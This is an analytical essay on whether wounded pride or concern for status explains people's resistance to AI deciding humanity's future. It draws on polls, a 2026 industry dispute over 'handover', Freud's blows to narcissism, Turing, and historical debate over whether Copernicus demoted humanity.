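# Wounded pride and status as explanations of why people resist AI authorship of the future

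## What the wounded-pride explanation claims

Many people want human beings to go on deciding humanity's future, and some want this even if AI systems would decide it well. They object to AI authorship, in which AI systems, and not human beings, decide humanity's future. According to the wounded-pride explanation, people resist AI authorship because it injures humanity's self-esteem or lowers its rank. On this view, AI is a fourth blow to human pride, after the three that Sigmund Freud credited to Copernicus, Darwin and himself. If the explanation is right, the wish to keep human beings in charge resembles a former champion's resentment at losing the title, and perhaps deserves no more weight.

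The wish to keep AI from deciding humanity's future is puzzling only if AI would decide well. If it would decide badly, everyone has a plain reason to resist, and pride isn't needed to explain it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) discusses at length a harder case described by the essayist Scott Alexander. People build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned (roughly, that its aims are good by human standards), and then let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Alexander would accept this. Someone who grants all the stipulations and still refuses has the wish even without the worry that AI would decide badly.

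It is hard to tell how many people would say no. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and about 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person. Teslo interprets these results as a rejection of AI even when it goes well. The results don't fully support that interpretation, because respondents could reject a hopeful future simply because they don't believe it would turn out so well.

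### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several large AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand such decisions over. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely pass authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents argue from self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars drive more safely than people, they say, people should drive far less, if at all. By the same reasoning, once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, holding on to control becomes irrational or even unethical.

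Executives elsewhere took the other side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the view that Axios, which published Mills's report, had linked to him. He opposes AI that governs a society but often welcomes AI that carries out a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, arguing that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, speed would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its reporting. Amodei had earlier come close to stating the wish directly when he said that in many cases people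 will want to stay in charge, even, in Mills's paraphrase, if they make worse decisions.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover remains a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from plainer statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours handover, but Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing, and the figure is best taken as an impression. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubted that the opponents had a plan. He found every alternative at least as bad as handover, except not building superintelligent AI at all. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI describes a "silent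 consensus" in the industry that machines will displace people as the driving force of society. He thinks its members share this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they find it good.

So serious people hold both positions, and some of them can act on their views. The dispute is much weaker evidence about motives. Nobody in it gave pride as a reason, but few people would. Executives also have products to sell to a wary public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Amodei's own denial came a week after Anthropic's shares began trading.

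### Denial, dislike and refusal

Resistance to AI may take any of three forms. Denial is the belief that AI cannot match people, dislike is an aversion to AI or what it makes, and refusal is an unwillingness to hand decisions to it.

A well-known case of denial is Noam Chomsky's argument in *The New York Times* in March 2023 that AI is incapable of real thought. He called such systems a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", a phrase that Bregman quotes in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* as an example of the political left refusing to face facts. Opinion polls also show dislike of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

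The essay *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) expresses refusal in terms of authorship. Jack Despain Zhou objects to powerful men who would hand "the pen that writes the story of our species" to a machine, and adds, "I do not consent." He also dislikes much AI-written work, and describes his dismay at a speaker whose slides were all plainly written by Claude. But he does not deny that AI is capable of genuine art.

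Other combinations are also easy to find. Wang, who builds AI for a living, wrote his sentence against handover while reflecting on an Anthropic breakthrough in mathematics, so he was not belittling the machines. An employee of a large AI laboratory disliked the prospect of AI rule but had stopped refusing it. He told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but that he could see no other option.

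This matters for the evidence because denial and dislike are much easier to study than refusal. Suppose psychologists showed that people rate a poem lower after learning that a machine wrote it, and that they do so to protect humanity's standing in poetry. That would explain their dislike of the poem, but the same people might be content to let AI set interest rates, or might refuse for reasons unconnected with poetry. To apply the finding to refusal, a researcher would have to show that the people who rate the poem lower also refuse to hand over decisions, and for the same reason. Denial raises a further difficulty, because anyone who sincerely believes that AI cannot think has an ordinary reason not to put it in charge, whatever led them to that belief.

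### Three claims in one

The wounded-pride explanation sounds like a single thesis, but people who use it to dismiss the wish for human authorship rely on three:

- Pride, or concern for status, causes the wish.
- The pride in question is of a defective kind: vain, say, or dependent on having someone to look down on.
- The wish therefore lacks justification.

In its strong form, the causal claim is that without the pride, people would no longer want humans to author the future. In a weaker form, pride only intensifies a wish they would have anyway, so it explains the tone of their resistance better than its existence. Pride may also have started the wish without sustaining it now, since a person can take up a cause out of vanity and stay with it for good reasons.

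Pride can cause the wish for humans to keep authoring the future without being a defect. Zhou reports that a Claude model can now identify him as the author of his unpublished essays. He has mixed feelings about this, including "a certain pride", since he spent years building a voice that belongs to nobody else. Few people would call that a vice. Suppose a large part of humanity felt the same way about its laws and cities, and wanted to go on making them for that reason. Pride would cause that wish, but a critic would still have to say what was wrong with it.

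Defective pride also doesn't settle whether the wish is justified. To extend Amodei's comparison with autocracy, the subjects of an efficient autocrat might demand the vote because they cannot bear to rank below the families at court. Their motive is petty, but they may still have a good claim to the vote on other grounds. A critic who infers from the petty motive that the demand is unjustified needs the further premise that nothing else supports it. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, and its success depends heavily on that premise.

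Showing that wounded pride does not cause people to resist AI authorship would not by itself justify their resistance. If the argument from self-driving cars is sound, and refusal would lead to many deaths, then refusal might be unjustified even in people who have never thought about humanity's rank.

### The rival explanations

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. Wounded pride would produce a majority like that, but so would at least five other things, so the result isn't evidence for any one of them over the others.

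Fear of harm is the most obvious alternative explanation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat from AI to human survival. If fear is behind the refusal, convincing proof of safety should weaken it. Distrust is a related explanation, but a person can distrust an AI's owner while thinking the AI itself is harmless. The same poll found Americans much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans. People also trust AI's makers even less than they trust AI, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026). If people refuse because they distrust the owners, their refusal should vary with who owns the system.

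Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, draw on a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries that gave respondents different employment scenarios. Demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and it fell sharply when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. The scenarios varied jobs and profits but presumably did little to humanity's standing relative to machines, so something other than pride changed the answers. However, the questions concerned AI in the workplace, which is very different from AI authorship.

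Religious belief gives some people a different reason to resist. Mills reported that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, appealed to Genesis and argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Better performance by AI would not weaken this reason, because it depends on whom God gave dominion to. A sceptic may answer that dominion is itself a high rank and that the doctrine flatters believers, but the sceptic would still need to show that they hold the doctrine because it flatters them.

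The remaining rival explanation is that people value self-government for itself, and would want to run their own affairs even if someone else could run them better. It is the hardest to tell apart from pride, because people often express both in the same words. The computer scientist David Duvenaud warns that AI may outcompete people in every part of society, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* includes "our place in shaping the world" among the things at risk. "Place" could mean a rank or a role. Elon Musk's prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors" is ambiguous in the same way, since a Labrador is less clever than its owner and also has no say in where it lives. Someone who minds being less clever has a complaint about status, while someone who minds having no say has a complaint about self-government. A world where AI outthinks everyone but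 people still make the laws ought to resolve only the complaint about self-government.

One person can have several of these motives at once. Zhou distrusts men who seek power, believes perfect alignment is impossible, thinks humans are right to put people first, and wants a future in which people perfect themselves. Anyone who says pride explains his refusal has to show that it adds something to that list. One can test this by returning to the hard case, in which the AI is safe, its owners are trustworthy, livelihoods are secure and no one has a religious objection. Fear, distrust, loss of work and religion no longer give people reason to refuse, so any remaining refusal has to come mainly from pride or from the value people put on governing themselves.

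### What each kind of evidence can establish

Texts can show who first described AI as a blow to human pride and what reasons people have given for their own resistance. They are poor evidence of what readers felt, and a writer who attributes wounded pride to others has not shown that they feel it. The historical record can show whether earlier discoveries, such as those in astronomy, humbled people as the familiar story claims. If they did not, the story is a much weaker precedent, although AI could still wound people's pride.

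Experiments are the best way to test the causal claim, because a researcher can threaten people's sense of human uniqueness and see whether their attitudes change. However, they usually measure dislike, in a short session with nothing at stake. Surveys can show how common refusal is and whether people who take pride in their group refuse more often, but a correlation doesn't show which attitude caused the other or whether something else caused both. Cases where machines have already overtaken the best humans show how people behave when the loss is real, but there are few such cases, and most come from games, which didn't affect how anyone was governed.

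None of this can show that a kind of pride is defective, or that a wish loses its justification because of how it arose. Those claims need philosophical argument, which cannot establish what anyone's motives are.

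## How Freud's three blows to human pride became four

Sigmund Freud drew up his list of blows in 1917 to explain why people rejected his theory. The list appears in a short essay usually known in English as "A Difficulty in the Path of Psycho-Analysis", which the Budapest magazine *Nyugat* first printed in Hungarian. The German text, Freud's *Eine Schwierigkeit der Psychoanalyse* (1917), calls each blow a *Kränkung*, meaning an insult or a hurt to someone's feelings. The early English translation, Freud's *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis* (1920), uses "blow" and "injury".

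### What Freud meant by narcissism

Freud used "narcissism" to mean the state in which libido stays with the ego, which is more general than the everyday sense of vanity and self-absorption. By libido he meant the mental side of the sexual instinct, in which he included the whole capacity for love. He argued that all of a child's libido is at first attached to the child's own person. Later some of it flows out to other people and things, and it can flow back, much as an amoeba pushes out parts of its body and draws them in. Some libido always stays with the ego, even in adults who love others deeply.

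Everybody has some narcissism in this sense, so it isn't a vice. When Freud says that a discovery wounded human narcissism, he is explaining why people reacted as they did, and he leaves open whether their self-love was defective. He is harsher about the beliefs that flattered that self-love, which he calls an illusion and a conceit.

Freud moves from the individual to the species in a single sentence by equating "universal Narcissism" with mankind's self-love. He doesn't explain how one person's self-love comes to depend on the standing of all humanity. Someone can be vain about their own cleverness without caring how clever their species is. Anyone who adds AI to Freud's list needs to explain this connection.

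### The three blows

The cosmological blow came from Copernicus. People had believed that the earth stood still at the centre of the universe, and Freud acknowledges that their senses supported this, since nobody feels the earth move. But he says they also took its central position as a sign of its dominance, which suited their inclination to see themselves as lords of the world. Aristarchus of Samos had already proposed in the third century BC that the earth moves around the sun, so Freud dates the blow from when the theory became generally accepted. Historians dispute whether people had taken pride in the earth's central position.

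Darwin and his collaborators and predecessors delivered the biological blow. Freud writes that human beings already dominated the other animals, but also denied them reason and claimed an immortal soul and divine descent for themselves. The theory of evolution put an end to this. Small children don't share the conceit, he says, and aren't surprised when animals talk in fairy tales. The peoples he calls primitive don't share it either, and are content to trace their descent from an animal. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his talk of universal narcissism, because they imply that the blow hurts only people whose culture has taught them to base their self-love on being separate from animals. If AI delivers a similar blow, it should hurt mainly those who have based their self-love on human intelligence, and they may be much more common in some societies than in others.

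Freud thought the psychological blow, which came from his own work, was the most painful. The ego believes that it hears of everything important in the mind and that its orders reach everywhere. Psychoanalysis teaches that nobody can fully tame the sexual impulses and that much of mental life is unconscious, which together mean that the ego "is not master in its own house". Freud compares the ego to an absolute ruler who relies on reports from his highest officials and never goes down to hear the people.

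The psychological blow comes closest to the dispute over AI authorship because it concerns who governs, whereas Copernicus and Darwin affected humanity's rank and its separateness from other things. Freud's blow still differs greatly from AI authorship, because he held that people never had the control they imagined, while people really do make the decisions that AI authorship would take from them. They can refuse to hand over those decisions, but they can only deny or resent a discovery.

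### A diagnosis of Freud's critics

Freud says at the start of the essay that the difficulty in his title is emotional, not intellectual. He argues that psychoanalysis alienates people's feelings, which makes them less willing to believe it. After describing the psychological blow, he concludes that it is no wonder the ego "obstinately refuses to believe in" psychoanalysis. The list of blows therefore began as Freud's explanation of why people rejected his own theory.

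Freud also had to explain why people who resisted psychoanalysis had spared the philosopher Schopenhauer, who had written earlier about an unconscious will and the importance of sex. He answered that Schopenhauer had made the point abstractly, while psychoanalysis used material that touches every individual personally. This implies that people would resist AI more strongly when it outperforms them at something they do themselves than when they merely hear that it might.

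Freud gave another version in his introductory lectures, where he called the psychological blow the "most bitter" and said it fell on a "craving for grandiosity". The Scientific American blog column *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud* quotes the passage and finds something narcissistic in Freud's rating his own blow above those of Copernicus and Darwin.

The essay contains very little evidence for the diagnosis. Freud answers one criticism on its merits, the charge that he reduces everything to sex. He replies that a chemist who studies chemical attraction doesn't deny gravity. But he names no critic and doesn't examine anyone's reasons for rejecting psychoanalysis. Some readers may have rejected it because it insulted them, and others because they found the evidence weak. A false theory that insulted people would also meet resistance, so the resistance doesn't support the theory.

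Freud placed psychoanalysis after the work of Copernicus and Darwin, who were right and whose opponents now look foolish. This invites readers to expect that psychoanalysis will be vindicated too. Adding AI to the list makes critics of AI look like the opponents of Copernicus before anyone has examined their objections.

### Copernicus and Darwin before Freud

The Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond paired Copernicus with Darwin more than thirty years before Freud did. In a eulogy after Darwin's death in 1882, which *Nature* reprinted the following year, he called Darwin "the Copernicus of the organic world". Du Bois-Reymond's biographer, Gabriel Finkelstein, told *Scientific American* that Freud took the idea from this eulogy. Finkelstein says Freud read du Bois-Reymond's popular essays, including the eulogy, and once planned to study with him in Berlin, but instead studied in Vienna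 under du Bois-Reymond's best friend. It seems likely that Freud borrowed the idea. Finkelstein adds that du Bois-Reymond got most of his own good ideas from earlier writers.

Du Bois-Reymond wrote that Copernicus reduced the earth to "the rank of an insignificant planet", but he thought Darwin had improved humanity's position. Before Darwin, people had placed man outside the animal kingdom, and now man "took his proper place at the head of his brethren". Freud saw the same theory as a demotion, writing that man is neither different from the animals nor better than they are. The theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether people feel humbled by it.

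### Turing and the unwilling intellectuals

The mathematician Alan Turing made a similar diagnosis of people who doubted that machines could think. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) traces it through several years of his work. In a 1948 report, Turing began his list of objections to intelligent machinery with an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He thought intellectuals were as prone to it as anyone, because "they have more to lose". He considered the objection purely emotional and thought it needed no refutation, though he expected that building the machines would have some effect on it.

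In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described what he called the "heads in the sand" objection. People who make it feel that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so they hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing explained that people like to believe humanity is superior to the rest of creation. They would most like to show that it is necessarily superior, because then it could never lose its "commanding position". He suggested offering the objectors consolation instead of an argument, and said they might find it in the transmigration of souls.

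Turing noticed a milder form of the feeling among people who argue from mathematical logic. Gödel's theorem implies that for any suitable machine there are questions it must get wrong or leave unanswered, and some philosophers infer that human minds can do something machines cannot. Turing admitted that catching a machine out gives people a feeling of superiority, but noted that they triumph over only one machine at a time and often make mistakes themselves. Here he suggested a motive but still treated the argument as one that deserved a reply, pointing out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits.

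Turing was explaining why people deny that machines can think, and the motives he described are mixed. Someone who expects dreadful consequences fears harm, while someone who dreads losing a commanding position may care about rank, power or both.

Turing distinguished losing rank from losing power in a talk on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. Broadcasts on this highbrow radio service typically reached about 90,000 people, according to an estimate in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004). Turing said that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do. He thought that humanity as a whole would "feel greatly humbled" even if people stayed in charge, perhaps by switching the machines off at crucial moments. He compared the prospect to being overtaken by pigs or rats.

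The people in this example are no longer the most intelligent but are still in control, so only their status has suffered. If Turing was right about how they would feel, staying in charge would not heal their wounded pride. Pride might still make them cling to control because it is the only distinction they have left, but Turing didn't make that argument.

In another talk from about the same time, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. He predicted great opposition to building such machines, which he attributed this time to religious intolerance and intellectuals' fear of losing their jobs. Turing's remarks fit the wounded-pride explanation better than any other writer's, yet he gave other motives when he imagined machines in charge.

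Gonçalves reads these passages as satire with a serious purpose. On this reading, Turing was mocking people who would give up independent thought to keep their power, and he hoped intelligent machines would help spread that power more widely. If so, his remarks were partly aimed at particular opponents, which makes them less reliable as claims about people in general.

### Machines join the list

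Machines joined Freud's series explicitly in the 1960s. In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Hong (2004) describes how computing and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, blurred the line between people and machines. Hong suggests that this could affect "man's ego", and argues that ideas of what is essentially human shifted from intelligence to emotion. But people also had other reasons to distrust technology in that decade, including widespread automation, alarm about pesticides and the stockpiling of hydrogen bombs.

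In "The Fourth Discontinuity" (1967), the historian Bruce Mazlish used "discontinuity" to mean a gap that people imagine between themselves and the rest of nature. Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each closed one, and Mazlish thought the gap between people and machines would be next. He traced distrust of technology to human pride and a refusal to admit that people and machines are continuous. In his later book based on the essay, he argued that people differ from machines only in degree, according to Publishers Weekly's *The Fourth Discontinuity*. Kirkus Reviews' *The Fourth Discontinuity* summed up each shock as the loss of "another claim to uniqueness" and found the case finally unconvincing. Mazlish's blow differs from Turing's because a machine can hurt someone's sense of uniqueness merely by being the same kind of thing as a person, even if it is much less intelligent.

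Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, took a similar view in his 1977 essay "What Computers Mean for Man and Society", reprinted alongside Mazlish's in Pylyshyn and Bannon's anthology *Perspectives on the Computer Revolution*. He thought the most heated attacks on computers had less to do with jobs or privacy than with the suggestion that people are machines. Simon's own research threatened scientists' pride in making discoveries. With Gary Bradshaw and Pat Langley, he built BACON, a family of programs that found scientific laws in data, among them Ohm's law and Kepler's third law. The psychologist Paul Meehl urged readers not to be shocked by the idea of a computer inventing theories just because it was "deeply threatening to the scientist's self-image".

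Meehl's remark appears in a footnote in Grabiner's *Computers and the Nature of Man* (1986). Grabiner, a historian of mathematics, also compares AI with the Copernican and Darwinian revolutions, but she doesn't use the comparison to diagnose critics. She argues that disputes about AI are really disputes about human nature, and she finds fault on both sides. She thinks some AI researchers stretched limited successes into a doctrine about what people are, much as some Darwinists used evolution to defend white supremacy and ruthless business practices.

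More recent writers have kept the series but changed the last blow. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), the philosopher Luciano Floridi credits Turing with ending humanity's unique position in reasoning and information processing. He writes mainly about how people should now understand themselves, and much less about why they resist. In 2024 Benjamin Bratton, a theorist of technology, called AI a "Copernican trauma" and sorted responses to it by the stages of grief, including denial and anger. That year the Brazilian scholars Lucia Santaella and Dora Kaufman named generative AI, which produces kinds of language and images that only people used to produce, as the fourth narcissistic wound.

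In one current version of the argument, people have fallen back on intelligence as their source of pride, so they keep looking for tasks AI can't do and choose a new test whenever AI passes one. People do change tests this way, but wounded pride is only one explanation. They may also realize, once a machine passes a test, that the test didn't measure what they cared about.

| Writer | What the blow hits | What the writer explains by it |
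|---|---|---|
| Freud, 1917 | Rank, separateness from animals, control of one's own mind | Denial of psychoanalysis |
| Turing, 1950 | Superiority and a commanding position | Denial that machines can think |
| Turing, 1951 radio talk | Rank, even where people keep control | A feeling of humiliation |
| Mazlish, 1967 | Uniqueness | Dislike of technology |
| Simon, 1977 | The belief that people are not machines | Dislike of computers |
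| Meehl, 1984 | Scientists' pride in inventing theories | Dislike of programs that invent them |
| Grabiner, 1986 | Ideas of human nature | Alarm among critics and overclaiming among enthusiasts |
| Floridi, 2014 | A unique place in reasoning | A change in how people see themselves |
| Bratton, 2024 | The uniqueness of human intelligence | Denial and dislike of AI |

Refusal is nobody's main subject here, so the series doesn't by itself explain why people want to go on deciding humanity's future.

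### The reasons the critics gave

These writers attribute motives to other people without measuring those motives. Their number adds little support for the interpretation, since the later writers mostly repeated an existing series. The texts do show that educated people have found the interpretation attractive for more than a century. A few of the people who fit the diagnosis also recorded their own reasons.

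Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, was Turing's most prominent opponent. In a 1949 lecture he argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Gonçalves shows that he also had political and religious worries. Jefferson thought that the idea of thinking like machines suited dogmas "inimical to man's happiness" and eroded beliefs that supported good conduct. He also resented physicists and mathematicians for intruding on a subject he thought belonged to physicians. That resentment does look like wounded pride, but on behalf of his profession rather than the human species.

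Martin Armstrong reviewed Turing's radio talk for *The Listener*, a BBC weekly. In a passage that Jones quotes, he admitted he disliked the idea of a thinking machine but said it didn't frighten him. He objected that the idea misused words by defining thought as a mechanical process. Armstrong may have been wrong about himself, and Turing believed that people seldom express the "heads in the sand" objection openly. But if a person's denial counts as another symptom, nothing they say could count against the diagnosis, so the evidence for it has to come from somewhere else.

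Scientists who doubted BACON could be suspected of protecting their self-image. Grabiner doubted it on historical grounds. Its makers said that the program started from the same point as the original scientists, but she showed that it had a long head start because it was given the relevant variables. Joseph Black, who discovered the law of heat that BACON rediscovered, first had to distinguish heat from temperature. Kepler could not directly observe how far each planet was from the sun and needed Copernicus's theory to calculate it. Her objection to BACON was correct regardless of how any scientist felt about being replaced.

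Joseph Weizenbaum objected to his own program, ELIZA (1966), which imitated a psychotherapist by picking out cues in what people typed and responding with stock phrases. People treated it as though it understood them, and some proposed using such programs for cheap therapy. According to Grabiner, this appalled Weizenbaum, who knew how little the program did and could hardly have felt outclassed by it. He feared that people who think of one another as machines will treat one another as means to an end. This objection is about how people treat each other, and it would be just as serious if humanity had no special status to lose.

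## Whether Copernicus and Darwin really humbled humanity

Freud assumed that people had been proud of living at the centre of the universe, and that Copernicus humbled them in 1543 with his theory that the earth circles the sun. Many scientists and textbooks have since repeated the story, and some add that wounded pride made people resist the theory. *The Copernican myths* (Singham, 2007) quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan, who called the theory the first of the "Great Demotions", and Martin Rees, who wrote that Copernicus "dethroned the Earth".

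Historians of ideas have disputed this story since the 1930s. They argue that people before Copernicus thought of the centre of the universe as its lowest and dirtiest place, so he raised the earth's status by moving it away from the centre.

### The bottom of the universe

Most European scholars in Copernicus's time accepted Aristotle's physics, in which "down" means towards the centre of the universe and "up" means away from it. Earth is the heaviest of the four elements, so it sinks to the centre and collects there in a ball. Everything below the moon changes and decays. The moon, planets and stars are made of a purer substance that never decays. Christians placed God's heaven beyond the outermost sphere of stars, so people on Earth lived as far from it as possible.

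The Roman writer Macrobius, in a passage quoted in *Pre-Copernican geocentrism was anything but geoelevantic* (2009), explained that the centre of a sphere is its bottom because no other place in it could be. Stoffel (2022), in *A Persistent Myth*, adds that the centre of a sphere makes a better bottom than a flat earth does, because something might always lie beneath a flat earth, but anyone who tried to go below the centre of a sphere would start going up again.

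The American historian Arthur Lovejoy wrote in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) that the centre was "not a position of honor" and that the dregs of creation sank to it. Since hell lay inside the earth, the devil was at the centre of the medieval universe. The French essayist Montaigne, writing a generation after Copernicus, still described humanity's home as "the filth and mire of the world" and the bottom storey of the house. Medieval scholars also knew that the earth was tiny. In the twelfth century the Jewish philosopher Maimonides reported that a walk from the earth to Saturn's sphere would take about 8,700 years, and asked how anyone could think that such things existed for his sake. The French philosopher Rémi Brague later added examples from Arabic and Hebrew writers.

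People's objections to Copernicus are even better evidence. In 1640 the English clergyman John Wilkins listed arguments that opponents of the new astronomy were still using. One was that the earth consists of baser matter than anything else, and so must lie at the centre, "which is the worst place". Anyone who argued this way thought Copernicus had put the earth too high. Lovejoy concluded that people opposed the theory partly because it gave humanity too dignified a home.

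Galileo Galilei was delighted that Copernicus's system raised the earth's status. In 1610, in his first report of his telescope observations, he wrote that the earth "is not the sump where the universe's filth and ephemera collect", as translated in Danielson's *The Bones of Copernicus* (2009). In his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), one speaker sums up the case for a moving earth by calling it "another of the celestial bodies, endowed with all the prerogatives" that belong to them. Simplicio, who defends Aristotle and wants to keep the earth at the centre, thinks less of it. He answers that the earth is dark and perishable, while the heavens are bright and unchanging.

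The astronomer Johannes Kepler was just as pleased. He compared the earth to a boat that carries people round the sun once a year to make their observations, and thought no globe nobler or more suitable for humans. But the new theory embarrassingly put the sun at the centre, which was considered the worst place in the universe. According to *The Copernican Demotion of Humans* (Danielson, 2009), Copernicus dealt with this by describing the centre as a throne from which the sun governs the planets.

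### How a promotion became a demotion

Stoffel, a Belgian historian of science, explains how later writers came to believe the opposite. He separates an astronomical system, which describes where the heavenly bodies are, from the values people attach to those places. He thinks people have assigned these values in two main ways.

In the vertical picture, the heavenly bodies are stacked in a column, with God and the stars at the top, the sun halfway down and the earth at the bottom. Power flows downwards. Most Christians who believed in a central earth saw the universe this way. In the spherical picture, power comes from the centre and weakens with distance, so the centre is the best place to be. This picture suited Copernicus's astronomy, and it suited Kepler's even better.

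Copernicus's theory has opposite implications for the earth's status in the two pictures. To someone who thinks spherically, the earth has lost the best place in the universe, though the loss may be easier to accept because the sun now has that place. To someone who thinks vertically, the lowly earth has risen for no obvious reason and the sun has fallen to the bottom. Stoffel argues that the two pictures coexisted for a time, and that some people accepted the new astronomy while still thinking vertically. Galileo understood both and used the contrast to make the old system look bad.

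Later writers forgot the vertical picture. They valued the centre themselves, so they assumed their ancestors had valued it too and must have been sorry to lose it. The mistake was easy to make because people often do give the central place to whoever matters most. Stoffel's example is a teacher in a lecture theatre.

Stoffel presents the two pictures as his own model, to be judged by how well it fits the texts. The model fits Wilkins's list and Galileo's remarks well. It also explains why the demotion story seemed obvious to intelligent people even though they had never met anyone humbled by Copernicus. It cannot show how many people held each picture, and most of the surviving evidence comes from scholars and poets.

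According to Stoffel, writers had firmly linked the earth's central place with human vanity by the second half of the seventeenth century. Danielson traces the link to two French books, Cyrano de Bergerac's fantasy of a journey to the moon (1657) and Bernard de Fontenelle's popular dialogue about other worlds (1686). Cyrano blamed belief in a central earth on human arrogance but cited no evidence. In 1810 Goethe wrote that the earth had had to give up "the colossal privilege of being the center of the universe". Stoffel thinks the story took on its familiar features between 1835 and 1925, under the influence of Darwinism, Freud's ideas and positivism, which holds that science is the only real source of knowledge. Freud's 1917 essay therefore helped form the story and isn't independent evidence for it.

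Singham suggests that religious opponents of Copernicus may have introduced the idea that he had demoted humanity, to turn people's pride against him. Singham gives no example, and Cyrano and Fontenelle both supported Copernicus.

### What people did have to be proud of

Stoffel thinks other critics of the story have gone too far, because belief in a central earth was somewhat human-centred. This came from the earth's stillness. Believers thought rest was better than motion, and that the earth rested while the nobler heavenly bodies travelled round it and supplied its needs. Many people took this to confirm that the universe existed for them. Stoffel argues that both sides in the dispute judged humanity's worth mainly by whether the earth stood still, and became interested in its central position only later. If so, Copernicus did take a privilege away, though not the one in the story. He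 still believed that the world had been created for man.

*Was there an association made between Geocentrism and Anthropocentrism* (2023) challenges Lovejoy, Brague and Danielson more strongly, with examples of writers before Copernicus who did connect the earth's position with human importance. The medieval Jewish philosopher Saadia Gaon reasoned that because the heavens surround the earth on every side, the purpose of creation must be found on earth. He concluded that this purpose must be man, since earth and water are lifeless and animals lack reason. Brague knew this passage but dismissed it as inconsistent with everything else from the period. Yet the Italian philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who called the lower world filthy in 1486, also imagined God telling man that he had been set at the centre so that he could look around more easily. Thomas Aquinas thought the earth the least noble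 of all bodies, but still held that the heavenly bodies were made for man's sake.

These examples show that people could believe they lived in the dirtiest part of the universe and still think very highly of themselves. The paper infers that Cyrano and Fontenelle were right about a major blow to human narcissism, but this doesn't follow. Aquinas ranked people above the stars because people have rational souls, and the earth's motion doesn't change that. Saadia's argument does depend on the earth's position, so a follower of his would have lost that argument, but a historian would still need to find such a follower and show that the loss hurt.

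Lovejoy also thought that medieval Christians had a high sense of their own importance, which he traced to their religious beliefs rather than to astronomy. They believed that the earth alone had rational inhabitants whose eternal fate was still undecided, that angels and devils fought over them, and that God had become human to save them. These beliefs survived when Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe. The idea that other planets have rational inhabitants was a much greater threat, since each of those worlds might need its own Adam and redeemer. That idea was older than Copernicus and did not follow from his theory. Theologians of the early seventeenth century knew of the difficulty, but Lovejoy found little sign that they thought it very serious.

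### Why people resisted Copernicus

If pride doesn't explain the resistance to Copernicus, scientific objections might. Singham, who relies heavily on the historian Thomas Kuhn, finds that most of the early opposition came from astronomers and physicists, who had good reasons. Aristotle's physics explained why stones fall and why the earth stays still. If the earth moved, nobody could say what moved it, or why a stone thrown straight up should land in the same place. Copernicus's system was about as complicated as the old one, since both used more than thirty circles, and its predictions were no more accurate. Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the age, rejected the earth's motion because he thought it created more problems than it solved.

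Religious critics mostly appealed to the Bible. Martin Luther objected in 1539 that Joshua had commanded the sun to stand still, which would make no sense if the sun never moved. Leading Catholic universities taught at least parts of Copernicus's book for decades, and the Church turned against the theory only in 1616.

*Physics Today*, which had published Singham's article, printed a reply the following year. In *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, Azaroff (2008) accused Singham of leaving out facts that support the popular account. Azaroff wrote that Copernicus shared his ideas with only a few fellow astronomers, and that Galileo feared the Church until a friend of his became pope. That pope later made Galileo recant. Azaroff thought both clergy and academics opposed the theory, chiefly because they were attached to Aristotle and to the status quo.

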